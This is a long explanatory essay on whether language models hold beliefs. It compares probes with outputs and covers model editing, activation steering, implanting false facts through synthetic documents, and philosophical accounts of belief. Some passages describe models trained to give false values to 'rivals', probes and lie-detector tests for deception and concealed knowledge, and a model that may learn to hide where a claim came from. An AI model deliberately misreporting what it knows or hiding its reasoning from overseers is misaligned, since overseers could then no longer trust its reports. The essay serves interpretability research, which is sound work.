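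Sometimes a model's output probabilities reveal the right answer without a probe. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, found that when a model answers incorrectly, the correct answer is often among its most probable candidates. Asked for the capital of Washington state, a model might answer "Seattle" while also giving "Olympia" a high probability. On one set of general-knowledge questions, Llama 3 8B's most probable token matched the correct answer 17.2% of the time, while at least one of its top five matched it 57.9% of the time.

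The second figure is probably too high. Tao and colleagues counted a token as a match if it shared three consecutive letters with the answer, so "Port" would match "Portland" even if the model was about to write "Port Moresby". Better evidence comes from questions where the model could say "unsure". When they blocked that reply, Llama 3 70B's accuracy on questions about well-known subjects rose from 11.2% to 23.0%. On some other datasets, blocking it made almost no difference.

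A model's second most probable answer, even when its probability is high, is not hidden knowledge as Gekhman and colleagues define it, because anyone who can see the output probabilities can find it. It also doesn't show a conflict within the model. A person who thinks Seattle is slightly more likely than Olympia to be the capital of Washington State will answer "Seattle", or "unsure" if they are cautious. In either case, they aren't concealing a belief that the capital is Olympia.

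### Where the right answer gets lost

A model may fail to retrieve an answer that it would recognise. Gekhman and colleagues' probe reads the activations after the model has processed both the question and a proposed answer, but a model facing an open question has no proposed answer to work from. Calderon and colleagues found, using questions alone, that models recognise answers they can't recall. A high probe score for an answer the model never generates may therefore be the same effect, measured internally. Researchers could test this by taking the reading during the open question, before any answer appears. If the probe detects nothing at that point, but the model answers correctly when given a hint or allowed to reason first, the problem is probably retrieval.

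If the right answer can be read from a model's internal states just before it answers wrongly, the model has at least partly retrieved that answer and the problem comes later. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) used three methods to read the internal states of eight models with 1–8 billion parameters just before the answer, in cases where the model's top choice for the answer's first word was wrong. The correct word still scored above up to eight decoys of the same kind in 23–43% of these failures, depending on the model and method. But the methods often disagreed about which failures these were, and all three found the correct word in only 10–16% of failures. For some facts, the model succeeded with one prompt format and failed with another. Ruscio and Thompson warn against treating these readings as beliefs, since later layers may transform or suppress the information.

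The way a program picks output tokens can also produce an answer other than the one to which the model gives the most probability. Suppose a model gives "Boston" a probability of 0.30, "NYC" 0.25 and "New York" 0.20. The two names for New York total 0.45, but a program that picks the single most probable option will print "Boston". *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examines errors of this kind, in which the correct concept has much of the probability but the program picks a competitor's token. Adding up the probabilities of all the ways to write each answer will reveal these errors.

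When a model's yes/no answers disagree with its internal states, the cause may be a badly placed threshold for answering "YES". Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, but the model said "YES" every time. A probe of its internal states ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96.4% of the time. The model's output scores also distinguished valid from invalid conclusions. "YES" always scored higher than "NO", which explains the answers, but the margin was larger for a valid conclusion than for an invalid one 88.7% of the time. Requiring a larger margin for "YES" raised accuracy from 50% to 81.0%. Showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect.

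Villuri and colleagues use the probe and the margin together to locate the failure:

| Margin ranks the answers well | Probe ranks the answers well | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The threshold is in the wrong place |
| No | Yes | The information does not reach the output |
| No | No | The model has not worked out the answer, or the probe can't find it |

The last result came from a puzzle in which the model had to track an ant's moves across a grid. With four to six moves, both the margin and the probe did little better than chance.

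In their logic task, the probe's advantage over the margin shrank to about one percentage point in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They conclude that most of what other researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output. This conclusion may be too broad. A model's general tendency to say "correct" raises its scores for all the proposed answers to a question without changing their order, and K depends only on that order. A misplaced threshold therefore can't explain why Gekhman and colleagues' probe ranked answers better than the model's own judgments did. Gekhman and colleagues' questions also required the model to recall obscure facts, while the logic task supplied all the premises.

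### When the probe is the source of the mismatch

A probe may find the right answer because it learned to do so from its training labels, even if the model had not identified that answer. Villuri and colleagues tested for this by removing the premises from the input, so that the model could not judge whether a conclusion followed. A probe still ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones 81.7% of the time, apparently because they sounded more plausible, compared with 96.2% when the premises were included. When the invalid conclusion used the same words as the valid one but swapped who did what to whom, the probe scored 91.5% with the premises and 59.2% without them. This much larger difference is good evidence that the model had compared these conclusions with the premises.

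Probes on a model's own written answers are especially prone to this problem. When Villuri and colleagues had a 4-billion-parameter model write its own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness better than a probe did. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) similarly found that activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points compared with features of the question. The paper gives a reason to expect this. A model has to represent its decision to answer or refuse, because it makes that decision, but it need not represent whether its answer is correct, since that depends on the world.

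Another control is to train the same kind of probe on random labels. Ruscio and Thompson's random-label probe found the correct word in 10–15% of failures, compared with 27–31% for the probe trained on real labels. Together, these checks suggest that models contain some right answers that they don't give, but that a probe's raw accuracy overstates how many.

### Models trained to say something else

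Training can reward an answer that conflicts with what a model learned earlier. Afterwards the model may still have the earlier information, or the training may have overwritten it. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) compares five models trained on plausible wrong answers with matched models trained on correct ones. Differences in activations between the matched models can show that dishonest training changed their internal states, but the paper does not claim that the dishonest models still knew the right answers. Censored Chinese models are a case from outside the laboratory. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), a probe on Qwen3 32B was barely better than chance at classifying responses to the study's own questions, with an AUROC of 0.553. Such a failure could mean that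 the information is gone or only that the probe measured the wrong thing.

*The Truth Was Never Gone*, introduced earlier for its advice on training probes, shows how easily the second possibility can look like the first. In its main experiment, the prompt gave a model a secret value, either 0 or 1, and then an "ally" or a "rival" asked for it. Training rewarded the model for giving allies the true value and rivals the false one. Each prompt used two new letters to stand for 0 and 1, so neither value had a fixed symbol. After training, a version of Gemma 2 9B gave rivals the false value in every test.

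*The Truth Was Never Gone* then compares two probes for the true value. The first was trained only on conversations with allies. In conversations with rivals, its AUROC was 0.006, meaning that it almost always ranked the false value above the true one. The second was trained on both kinds of conversation and scored a perfect 1.000 on the same activations. The activations therefore still encoded the true value, although the first probe's result might have suggested that the model had come to represent the falsehood as true.

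The labels explain the confusion, because the true value and the value the model should report differ only with rivals:

| Speaker | True value | Value to report |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

A probe trained only on honest conversations with allies may track the value the model will report rather than the true value. If so, it will get the truth backwards with every rival, and testing it on more honest conversations won't reveal the problem. In another model, two probes were both perfect with allies but had AUROCs of 0.080 and 0.986 with rivals.

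The better probe was trained on about twice as many examples, including conversations with rivals, so the separation of the labels may not fully explain its success. More importantly for questions about belief, the prompt stated the secret value, so the probe may have detected a copy of the prompt rather than anything the model had concluded. When the model had to infer the value, none of the versions tested deceived rivals reliably. The experiment therefore shows only that a fact just supplied to a model can remain readable when the model misreports it.

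### Telling a refusal to answer from ignorance

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a police method of showing a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looking for a stronger reaction to it. Dingeto's version gives a model a question with several possible answers and reads from its activations which one it recognises. Across eight models, this identified the known answer with 70–87% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. The reading stayed high when a model was hiding the answer. After unlearning, a kind of training meant to remove knowledge, it dropped to the level found for facts the model had never known.

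This distinguishes a model that has the answer from one that doesn't, but it does not show that a model with the answer is deliberately withholding it. A retrieval failure could come with the same strong recognition. Deliberate misstatement should stop when the truth serves the model better, whereas a retrieval failure should not depend on who is asking or what is at stake. If training has taught the model a fixed reply, the model should also keep giving that reply when it no longer brings any advantage, and a copy of the model from before the training should answer differently.

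Even an answer that changes with the audience doesn't prove intent. The model in the ally-and-rival game changed its answer based on one word in the prompt, and it may have learned only a rule for when to reverse a value. Some probes are designed to detect deceptive intent directly. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), probes trained on the same statements with honest and deceptive instructions respond more to intent than to content. If so, they might detect that a model is lying, but they could not identify which answer it believes.

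### Four readings of a mismatch

Suppose a researcher applies a well-controlled probe while the Ardale model answers "Who is the mayor of Ardale?" The probe's result favours Ruth Venn, but the model's answer is "Tom Pell". This disagreement has at least four possible interpretations.

The model may have one belief, that Venn is the mayor, and express it badly. In that case, a researcher should be able to bring out her name without giving the model any information about Ardale, for example by rewording the question, showing the model examples about other towns, or adding up the probabilities of "Venn", "Ruth Venn" and "Mayor Venn". The model's bets and decisions should also favour Venn. The small model that always said "YES" fits this reading fairly well, because four worked examples were enough to make its answers follow the distinction already present in its margin. A liar also has a single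 unexpressed belief, but a change of incentive should bring it out where a change of format might not.

The model may instead have two conflicting beliefs, in which case each should guide more than one response. When a prompt refers to the office, the model might address a letter to Mayor Pell, describe Pell's career when asked about the mayor's background, and bet on Pell. When a prompt names Venn, it might treat her as the mayor in all the same ways. Both patterns would have to remain after controlling for guessing and for a bias towards "Yes". Saying "Pell" in half of its samples and "Venn" in the other half would not be enough, because a single credence near 0.5 explains such a split more simply than two beliefs do. Orgad and colleagues found many questions on which a right and a wrong answer competed like this.

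On the third reading, the activations contain information about Venn that is not part of any belief. The evidence would be a probe that succeeds while nothing the model says or chooses ever reflects what the probe finds. The ally-and-rival game produced something close to this. Two of the trained models gave rivals the same value whatever the secret value was, yet a probe trained on both kinds of conversation still read the secret value perfectly. The information was present with rivals but did not affect the answer, although these models did use it with allies. To conclude that a model has information about Venn without a belief, the researcher would have to look for effects of that information in many conditions and find none.

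Finally, the model may really believe that Pell is the mayor, and the probe may have picked up something else, such as which name appears more often with the office. The model should then keep naming Pell when the question is reworded or asked in a new conversation, bet on him, and answer related questions consistently. A probe trained on what the model accepts, instead of on what is true, should also favour Pell. Yang and Jia's probe was better at predicting which answers models would take back than at detecting wrong answers, which shows that an internal signal can favour a wrong answer.

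Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tests how firmly a model holds to its mistakes. Tran took 81 wrong answers that a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen had repeated when asked again. Asking several more times corrected two of them, and starting a new conversation corrected none. Stating the right answer corrected 75–95%, depending on how the user phrased it. A probe trained to recognise correct first answers gave higher scores both when the model repeated a wrong answer and when it switched to the right one, so it seemed to track whatever answer the model was settling on. These results suggest that the model believes what it says, but two findings complicate this reading. When Tran let the model abstain, it did so for 94% of the persistent errors, which would be odd if it firmly believed them. However, it also abstained on 62% of the answers it had consistently got right, so it may simply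 tend to abstain when given the option. The probe result also did not hold on new questions for four of the other models tested.

Tran also compared the probe with three other measures of confidence in the same conversations. The confidence that the Qwen model stated fell as the conversation went on, even when its accuracy was flat or rising. The probability it assigned to its own wording often rose at the same time. The probability it assigned to its answer being true hardly moved unless the user proposed a wrong answer. Tran argues that measures that respond to different things can't all be estimates of one underlying confidence. That seems right, but one of them could be a good estimate while the others are distorted. For example, stated confidence that drops merely because the user keeps talking looks more like a fault in the measure than a change of mind. Still, the results mean that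 a researcher can't establish a mismatch in the Ardale case by comparing one internal measure with one answer, because a different measure might have agreed with "Tom Pell".

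## Changing an internal state to see whether the answers follow

A probe reading and an answer may agree only because both depend on something else, such as how often a name appears next to an office. Researchers can learn more by changing the model's internal state and seeing which outputs change. If one state underlies the model's yes/no answers, its answers to open questions and the probe readings, changing that state should change all three, along with any conclusions that depend on it. We can call this the common-state test.

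To run this test on the Ardale model, a researcher could try to make the model take a third person, Ida Marsh, to be the mayor. A new name is useful because the model's answers about Pell and Venn already conflict.

| What the researcher checks afterwards | If one state lies behind everything | If only the open answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| "Who is the mayor of Ardale?" | Ida Marsh | Ida Marsh |
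| "Is Ida Marsh the mayor of Ardale?" | Yes | No, or a guess |
| "Is Ruth Venn the mayor of Ardale?" | No | Yes |
| Probe score for "Ruth Venn is the mayor of Ardale" | Low | High |
| "Who signs letters from the mayor of Ardale?" | Ida Marsh | Possibly Pell or Venn |

Answers about other towns should not change. If the model starts naming Ida Marsh as their mayor too, the researcher has only made the model more likely to produce her name.

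### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

An early attempt to find and change a single fact came from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first used a method called causal tracing to find out which activations matter when a model recalls a fact. It compares three runs of the same prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in":

1. In the clean run, the researchers record the activations and the probability of "Paris".
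2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Eiffel Tower", which makes "Paris" less likely.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but return the activations at one token and one layer to their clean values.

effect of the restored activations = P(Paris in the restored run) − P(Paris in the corrupted run)

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activations at layer 15 on the last token of the subject ("Tower" in this example) recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the small networks inside the layers contributed much more than attention did.

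Meng and colleagues then edited the weights of one of these small networks. They treated a weight matrix W as a store that returns a value when given a key. The key k is the pattern of activity that "Eiffel Tower" produces, and the value v is a pattern from which later layers can get the tower's properties. To move the tower, they searched for a v that made the model predict "Rome", and changed the matrix as follows:

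new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes the keys that ordinary text produces. Including it limits the edit's effect on other facts. Multiplying the new matrix by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, so "Eiffel Tower" now retrieves the new value. For any other key j, the output changes by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k)ᵀj, which the method is designed to keep small.

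In a test on 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time to the prompt used for the edit and 88.1% of the time to a rewording, while its accuracy on unrelated facts stayed at 24.2%. The tower's new location also affected details that the edit had not mentioned. For example, one edited model wrote that the tower was right across from St Peter's Basilica.

*But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested such edits, mostly in GPT-2, with prompts that did not name the edited subject. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a prompt that started from Rome still produced text about the Colosseum, and a prompt about Paris still produced text that placed the tower there. Another edit changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The model's output was "English" when the prompt contained her name but "French"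 when it described her by a film she had appeared in.

The formula helps explain these failures. The edit changes what the matrix returns for the key that "Eiffel Tower" produces, and a prompt about Rome produces different keys. Whether the edit affects another prompt depends on how similar the keys are, which may not match what follows logically. For example, in the post, an edit to what "cheese" is made from changed the output for some individual cheeses but not for the French word "fromage".

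The edit therefore fails the common-state test. One explanation is that the model had no single state for the tower's location, only separate links from the tower to Paris and from Paris to the tower. The reversal curse also suggests this. Alternatively, a common state may exist, but the edit bypassed it.

A successful edit doesn't show where the model had stored the original fact either. Later researchers found that the layer where tracing locates a fact need not be the best one to edit. This makes sense because tracing identifies activations that can restore an old answer, while editing needs only a place from which a new answer can override the old one. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

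Short tests can also be misleading about how far an edit has spread. In *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues found very little relationship between an edit's performance in long passages and its score on earlier tests, which covered only the next few words.

### Flipping a disc on an Othello board

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues had more success with the board game Othello. They trained a small GPT-style model on lists of moves, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was empty or held a black or white disc.

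To test whether the model used the board state that probes could read from its activations, the researchers altered those activations until the probes read one disc as having changed colour. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced that board.

In Othello, a legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, so changing one disc can make some moves legal and others illegal. The researchers changed the model's internal representation of one square, without specifying which moves to add or drop, and the model's predictions for several moves changed to match. This is good evidence that one internal state affected many of the model's choices, rather than just raising the probability of one particular answer.

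The result may not carry over to facts about mayors. Every move in an Othello game depends on the whole board, so keeping one record of the board greatly helps a model predict moves. Linking each person to the right office in both directions helps much less in predicting text about a town. The model also works out the board from the moves in its prompt, so the experiment bears on its state during one game rather than on a belief stored in the weights. The model could only predict moves, so nobody could compare its yes/no answers with its answers to open questions.

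### Strengthening the answer a model didn't choose

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) performed a similar intervention on ordinary language models in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*. They asked questions such as "What is the capital of France?" after a false claim that the answer is New York. As the model reasoned in writing before giving its final answer, they measured how strongly its activations represented "Paris" and "New York".

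To find out what an activation pattern represented, they inserted it into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then wrote about New York, they counted the pattern as representing New York. The dominance of an answer is the share of patterns, across layers and words, that represent it.

For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the median dominance of the true answer minus that of the false one was 0.45 with no false claim in the prompt. It fell to −0.35 when the prompt asserted that New York was the capital, but only to 0.34 when the prompt merely called New York a city, so the measure reflects more than which names appear in the prompt.

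The researchers then took a pattern that represented the answer the model had not chosen and added it to the model's activations at intervals while it reasoned. They counted a trial as a success if this moved the final scores of the two answers in the intended direction, even if the model's answer stayed the same. Success rates for factual questions were 67–85% in Gemma and 76–83% in Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 50% by chance. Rates were similar for questions about what a pronoun refers to. Random noise and unrelated patterns had no comparable effect.

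In another experiment, the same kind of intervention that changed the model's answers also changed how it rated its own internal state. Gemma was given labelled examples and had to rate how strongly its own activations represented an answer, without being told what the labels meant. Its accuracy without intervention was 42–48%, compared with 33% for guessing. Adding a pattern for the false answer raised the share of "high" ratings for that answer from 17% to 47%, and lowered the share for the true answer from 35% to 23%.

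It is less clear whether that state is a belief. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as a representation that guides the model's response, whether or not the model takes it to be true. A pattern can also represent New York without representing it as the capital of France. Chalmers similarly distinguishes finding a system's concepts from finding its propositions, because a system with both "kill" and "humans" active could be representing either "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

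The experiment did not include yes/no questions, which would help here. If the added pattern only makes the words "New York" more likely, it should have little effect on the answer to "Is Paris the capital of France?", because neither "Yes" nor "No" contains those words. If the pattern changes what the model takes the capital to be, "No" should become more likely.

### Implanting a fact with thousands of documents

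Researchers can also change a model's state by training it. In synthetic document fine-tuning, another language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that present a false claim as true, and the researchers train the model on them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Believe It or Not* to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each fact, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

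They used three tests of how deeply a model believes a claim. The first is whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. The second is whether the claim survives challenges, including a debate with another model. The third is whether the model's activations represent the claim the way they represent true facts.

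For comparison, they tried a persuasive prompt and AlphaEdit, a newer method related to the Eiffel Tower one. AlphaEdit often changed one aspect of a fact without producing a coherent belief, and giving it more rewordings of each claim didn't consistently help. Prompted models used the false claim in related tasks but often abandoned it under pressure. Models trained on documents also used it in related tasks and usually maintained it under pressure, except when it contradicted basic knowledge. More reasoning made little difference. When Slocum and colleagues had a version of Qwen reason at greater length about six implanted facts, it switched between the false claim and the true one partway through in at most 10% of cases.

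Plausibility mattered a lot. One of the least plausible claims was that gravity follows an inverse cube law, so that doubling the distance between two objects divides the force by eight instead of four. The trained model used this law to solve physics problems but correctly called it false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it. In an access table, these two tasks would be rows with conflicting information. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* describes models in general as having "belief-like behavioral tendencies" instead of crisp beliefs, which fits this case.

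Another comparison shows that training can change a model's direct answers about a claim more than it changes the model's performance on tasks that depend on the claim. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how different they were from one another, at one extreme making every document a paraphrase of the same description. Variety made little difference to the models' answers to direct questions about the claim, but models trained on more varied documents did much better on tasks that depended on it indirectly. A researcher who asked only direct questions would have missed most of the difference.

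### What probes detect in an implanted fact

Slocum and colleagues first used a standard truth probe, trained on 200 questions about general knowledge. For most implanted facts, it scored the false claim as true and the original fact as false. It did the same when the false claim appeared only in a prompt, although prompted models often gave up the claim when challenged. A probe reading and related answers can therefore change together even if the change doesn't last. In the prompted model, both may change just because of the text of the prompt.

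The researchers then ran a stricter test in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained each probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 facts, then tested it on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all the invented events set after the model's original training data ended and three of the five set before then. For the claims the probes missed, the researchers found no simple linear difference between the implanted falsehood and a true fact.

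A probe that finds a difference may have detected traces of the synthetic documents' style rather than disbelief. Those documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. Including implanted true facts in the probe's training set reduces this problem, because the documents for those facts were synthetic too.

Role play is another possible explanation for an implanted belief. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on conversations with instructions that identified a claim as false and told the model to pretend it was true. The model stopped acting as if the claim was true once they removed the instructions. But putting a warning at the top of each synthetic document that its contents were false had little effect, except on the least plausible claims. Models trained on the documents in the usual way also stuck to many of the false claims when doing so would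 cause harm, whereas a model told to pretend was more likely to drop them. These results make role play a less likely explanation, though Smith and colleagues point out that implanted beliefs can still depend on role and context. They also note that researchers have to check for an implanted belief with much the same methods they would use for any other belief, so a successful implant can't serve as an independent standard for those methods.

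The effects of training on synthetic documents do not always spread as far. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training a model on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the sentiment of its answers to directly related questions, but not its answers to loosely related ones or its behaviour in practical tasks. This may be partly because these topics involve attitudes as well as facts.

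### A model trained to accept whatever the prompt states

Training a separate model for each false fact is slow. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one model that treats any claim in a special part of its prompt as something it already knows. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of facts, putting the relevant fact before each document, then tested it on false facts it had never seen. One was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, which they tested with questions such as how many metres above sea level Canada's capital is.

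A response counted as showing belief only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning that the prompt had supplied it. On simple questions about unseen facts, the share of responses that met this standard was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The trained model was less likely to stick to a claim under pressure than models trained on that claim alone.

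The researchers also looked inside the model with the Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle layers into words the model is inclined to produce later. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared while the model was answering. In the original model, a false claim in the prompt raised this measure well above its usual level. In the trained model, the measure looked the same for false claims as for true ones. This is better evidence than the answers alone, but the researchers had fitted the lens to the original model. If training changed how the model represents falsehood, the lens could miss the new representation.

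In a further stage, they rewarded the model for using the claim without mentioning the prompt. This raised the belief rate on several tests, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that it made the rate harder to trust, because the model may only have learned to stop mentioning its source. The common-state test has the same weakness if a model has been trained to give the answers the test predicts.

### Reactions that carry a belief with them

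A stricter way to look for a common state is to train a model on one kind of response and test it on others. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with beliefs about oneself. It draws on the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory that a core belief, such as "I am incapable", shapes a person's immediate reactions, rules for living, ways of coping, memories and explanations of events.

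The researchers trained ten models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on about 340 short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. Each version of a model learned reactions written from one of six core beliefs about oneself: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. The reactions almost never named the belief. The researchers then presented other situations with six possible replies, one for each belief, and recorded which reply had the highest probability under the model.

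On the five kinds of response that the training had not covered, the models chose the reply matching the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often, up from an average of 16.7%. A generally gloomy or cheerful tone explains only part of this increase. When the models chose one of the three replies with the same tone as the trained belief, they chose the one expressing that belief 46–52% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance.

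Wu and colleagues also found internal evidence in three of the models. For each belief, they used only the questions about immediate reactions to estimate the direction in which training had moved a model's activations. Adding this direction to the activations of a model without that training also shifted its choices on the other kinds of response. The largest shifts were 30–60% of those that training produced. So one internal change accounts for part of the spread, but much of the rest remains unexplained.

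The training affected unrelated tasks too. Models trained to react as if they were incapable answered "I don't know" more often to factual questions. When that option wasn't available, they did about as well as models trained to react as if they were capable. But when the researchers offered "I don't know" for questions both groups had got right without it, the "incapable" models chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the "capable" ones. A model's "I don't know" is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the information, since a change unrelated to the fact can produce that answer.

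The shared state may not be a belief. In one of the Llama models, the shift fell to 6.1 points and was no longer specific to the trained belief once the researchers subtracted the score each reply got after a neutral prompt. Much of the effect in that model was therefore a preference for certain kinds of sentence, whatever the situation. On standard rating questionnaires, the models became more positive or negative overall but did not show the differences between beliefs that Beck's theory predicts. Wu and colleagues use "belief" only for a pattern of responses that behaves as the theory says a belief should.

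### How an intervention can work without a common state

An intervention may produce the expected answer by putting the model in a state it would never enter by itself. Many experiments add a pattern to a model's activations, and a large enough addition can push them far outside their normal range. Whatever the model does then may reveal little about how it normally reaches an answer. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues reduced this risk by rescaling the activations h after each addition:

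new h = (h + αh′) × ‖h‖ / ‖h + αh′‖

Here h′ is the added pattern, α is its strength, and ‖h‖ is the length of h. For example, if h is (3, 0), h′ is (0, 4) and α is 1, the sum is (3, 4), which has a length of 5. Rescaling gives (1.8, 2.4), which has the original length of 3 but points mostly in the direction of the added pattern. Keeping the length constant prevents unusually large activations, but the result may still be a combination that ordinary text would never produce.

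One safeguard is to use activations that the model itself has produced. In the Ardale case, a researcher could record activations while the model reads about a town whose mayor is Ida Marsh, then substitute them while it processes a question about Ardale. The researcher could also start with small changes. If the answers depend on a common state, the probabilities of "Ida Marsh" to the open question and "No" to the question about Venn should both rise before either answer changes. If the answers change only after a large change to the activations that also disrupts the model's answers about other towns, the result is much less informative.

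Even realistic activations can encode the name "Ida Marsh" without encoding the claim that she is mayor. Researchers could control for this by substituting activations from a passage in which she is the town's baker. Both substitutions would make her name more prominent, but only activations from the passage in which she is mayor should make the model answer that Ruth Venn is not the mayor.

Training has a different weakness, because it can change many separate states at once. Forty thousand documents about Ida Marsh would include sentences that go from her name to her office, sentences that go from the office to her name, and passages about what the mayor does. A model could learn each of these separately and still pass every check in the table for Ardale. To test whether its answers depend on a shared state, the researcher would have to leave some of this material out. For example, the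 documents could always put Marsh's name before her office, as in "Ida Marsh, the mayor of Ardale, opened the library", and never mention Pell or Venn. If the trained model then answered "Ida Marsh" to "Who is the mayor of Ardale?" and "No" to "Is Ruth Venn the mayor of Ardale?", a shared state would explain the answers much better than separately learned ones.

A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might have no common state, or might have one that training in a single direction didn't reach. It might also have several copies of the fact, so that some answers still depend on copies that weren't changed. Any of these could explain why the edited GPT-2 gave some answers that put the Eiffel Tower in Rome and others that still put it in Paris.

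## What theories of belief say about a mismatch

Suppose a researcher probed and altered the Ardale model until she knew exactly which internal states led to which answers. Two philosophers could accept all her findings and still disagree about whether the model believes that Ruth Venn is the mayor, because they disagree about what a belief is.

### Representationalism

According to representationalist theories, which Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske defended, someone believes a proposition if she has an internal state that represents it and that state plays the right role in her thinking and behaviour. A high probe score for "Ruth Venn is the mayor of Ardale" is evidence only for the first condition, and it isn't conclusive, since a state can carry information about something without representing it.

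Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), collect five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation, and argue that language models meet all of them to some degree:

- The state carries information about something in the world, as smoke does about fire.
- It affects what the system does. If researchers change a model's representation of "these" in "I ate these" from plural to singular, "apple" should become more likely as the next word and "apples" less likely.
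- Its effects follow ordinary patterns of reasoning.
- Relations among such states mirror relations among the things they stand for. GPT-3, which had learned only from text, could match blue colour words to numerical colour codes after seeing examples only for red ones.
- A process of selection favoured the state for the information it carries. In animals this process is evolution, and in language models it is training.

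The condition about selection helps explain how a representation can be wrong. Millière and Buckner give the example of a state in a frog's brain that is usually caused by flies and occasionally by bees. If the state stood for whatever causes it, it would mean "fly or bee" and could never be wrong. If it stands for what evolution selected it to detect, it is wrong when a bee triggers it. Similarly, if training selected a state in the Ardale model for tracking who holds an office, that state can represent the wrong person as mayor.

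Goldstein and Levinstein think that a belief must guide what the system does as well as represent something. They doubt that a representation counts as a belief if it guides behaviour under some prompts and not others, as in the Ardale model. Suppose an intervention showed that one state representing Venn as mayor produces both the "Yes" and the answer "Mayor of Ardale". A representationalist could then say that the model believes Venn is the mayor but fails to retrieve her name when asked who the mayor is, much as a person can forget a name without losing the belief. If another stored state represents Pell as mayor and produces the answer "Tom Pell", the model has two contradictory beliefs. Representationalists can easily accept this, since a memory can contain conflicting entries.

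### Dispositionalism

Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is someone who tends to act, feel and think in certain ways, whatever in her brain makes her do so. Similarly, to believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them and think less of a friend's taste for buying a pair. An alien with the same dispositions would have the belief too, even if its internal structure were completely different.

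Schwitzgebel defends this view by asking why people care what others believe. Suppose Trina and Jordan act, feel and reason the same way about plaid dungarees, but have different internal structures. If we said that Trina believes the dungarees are hideous while Jordan only "schmelieves" it, we would soon want a word for what the two have in common. That word would be more useful than "believes" or "schmelieves", and we would apply it to new acquaintances without examining their brains.

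The relevant dispositions include conscious experiences, such as surprise or a silent thought. Schwitzgebel would therefore count a system with no experiences as a borderline believer at best, and expects researchers to disagree for a long time about whether AI systems have any. To avoid waiting for an answer, he proposes the term "belief*", pronounced with or without the asterisk, for a state that involves the right behaviour and inferences but need not involve consciousness. A language model believes* a proposition if:

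1. it consistently affirms the proposition when asked about it directly;
2. it often affirms it when the proposition is relevant to something else it is writing;
3. it rarely denies the proposition or its obvious consequences, or claims not to know;
4. it commonly draws obvious and relevant conclusions from the proposition and its other beliefs*;
5. these dispositions are fairly stable unless new evidence comes up.

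The Ardale model affirms "Ruth Venn is the mayor" when a question contains her name, but its answer to the open question amounts to a denial, given that Ardale has only one mayor. Nobody has tested what conclusions it draws. It meets the stability condition in an odd way, because its answers split the same way from one trial to the next. Schwitzgebel treats mixed patterns like this as in-between cases, in which attributing the belief is neither quite right nor quite wrong. On this view, a probe has no hidden fact to reveal about whether the model holds the belief, though its reading may still help predict how the model would behave in untested situations.

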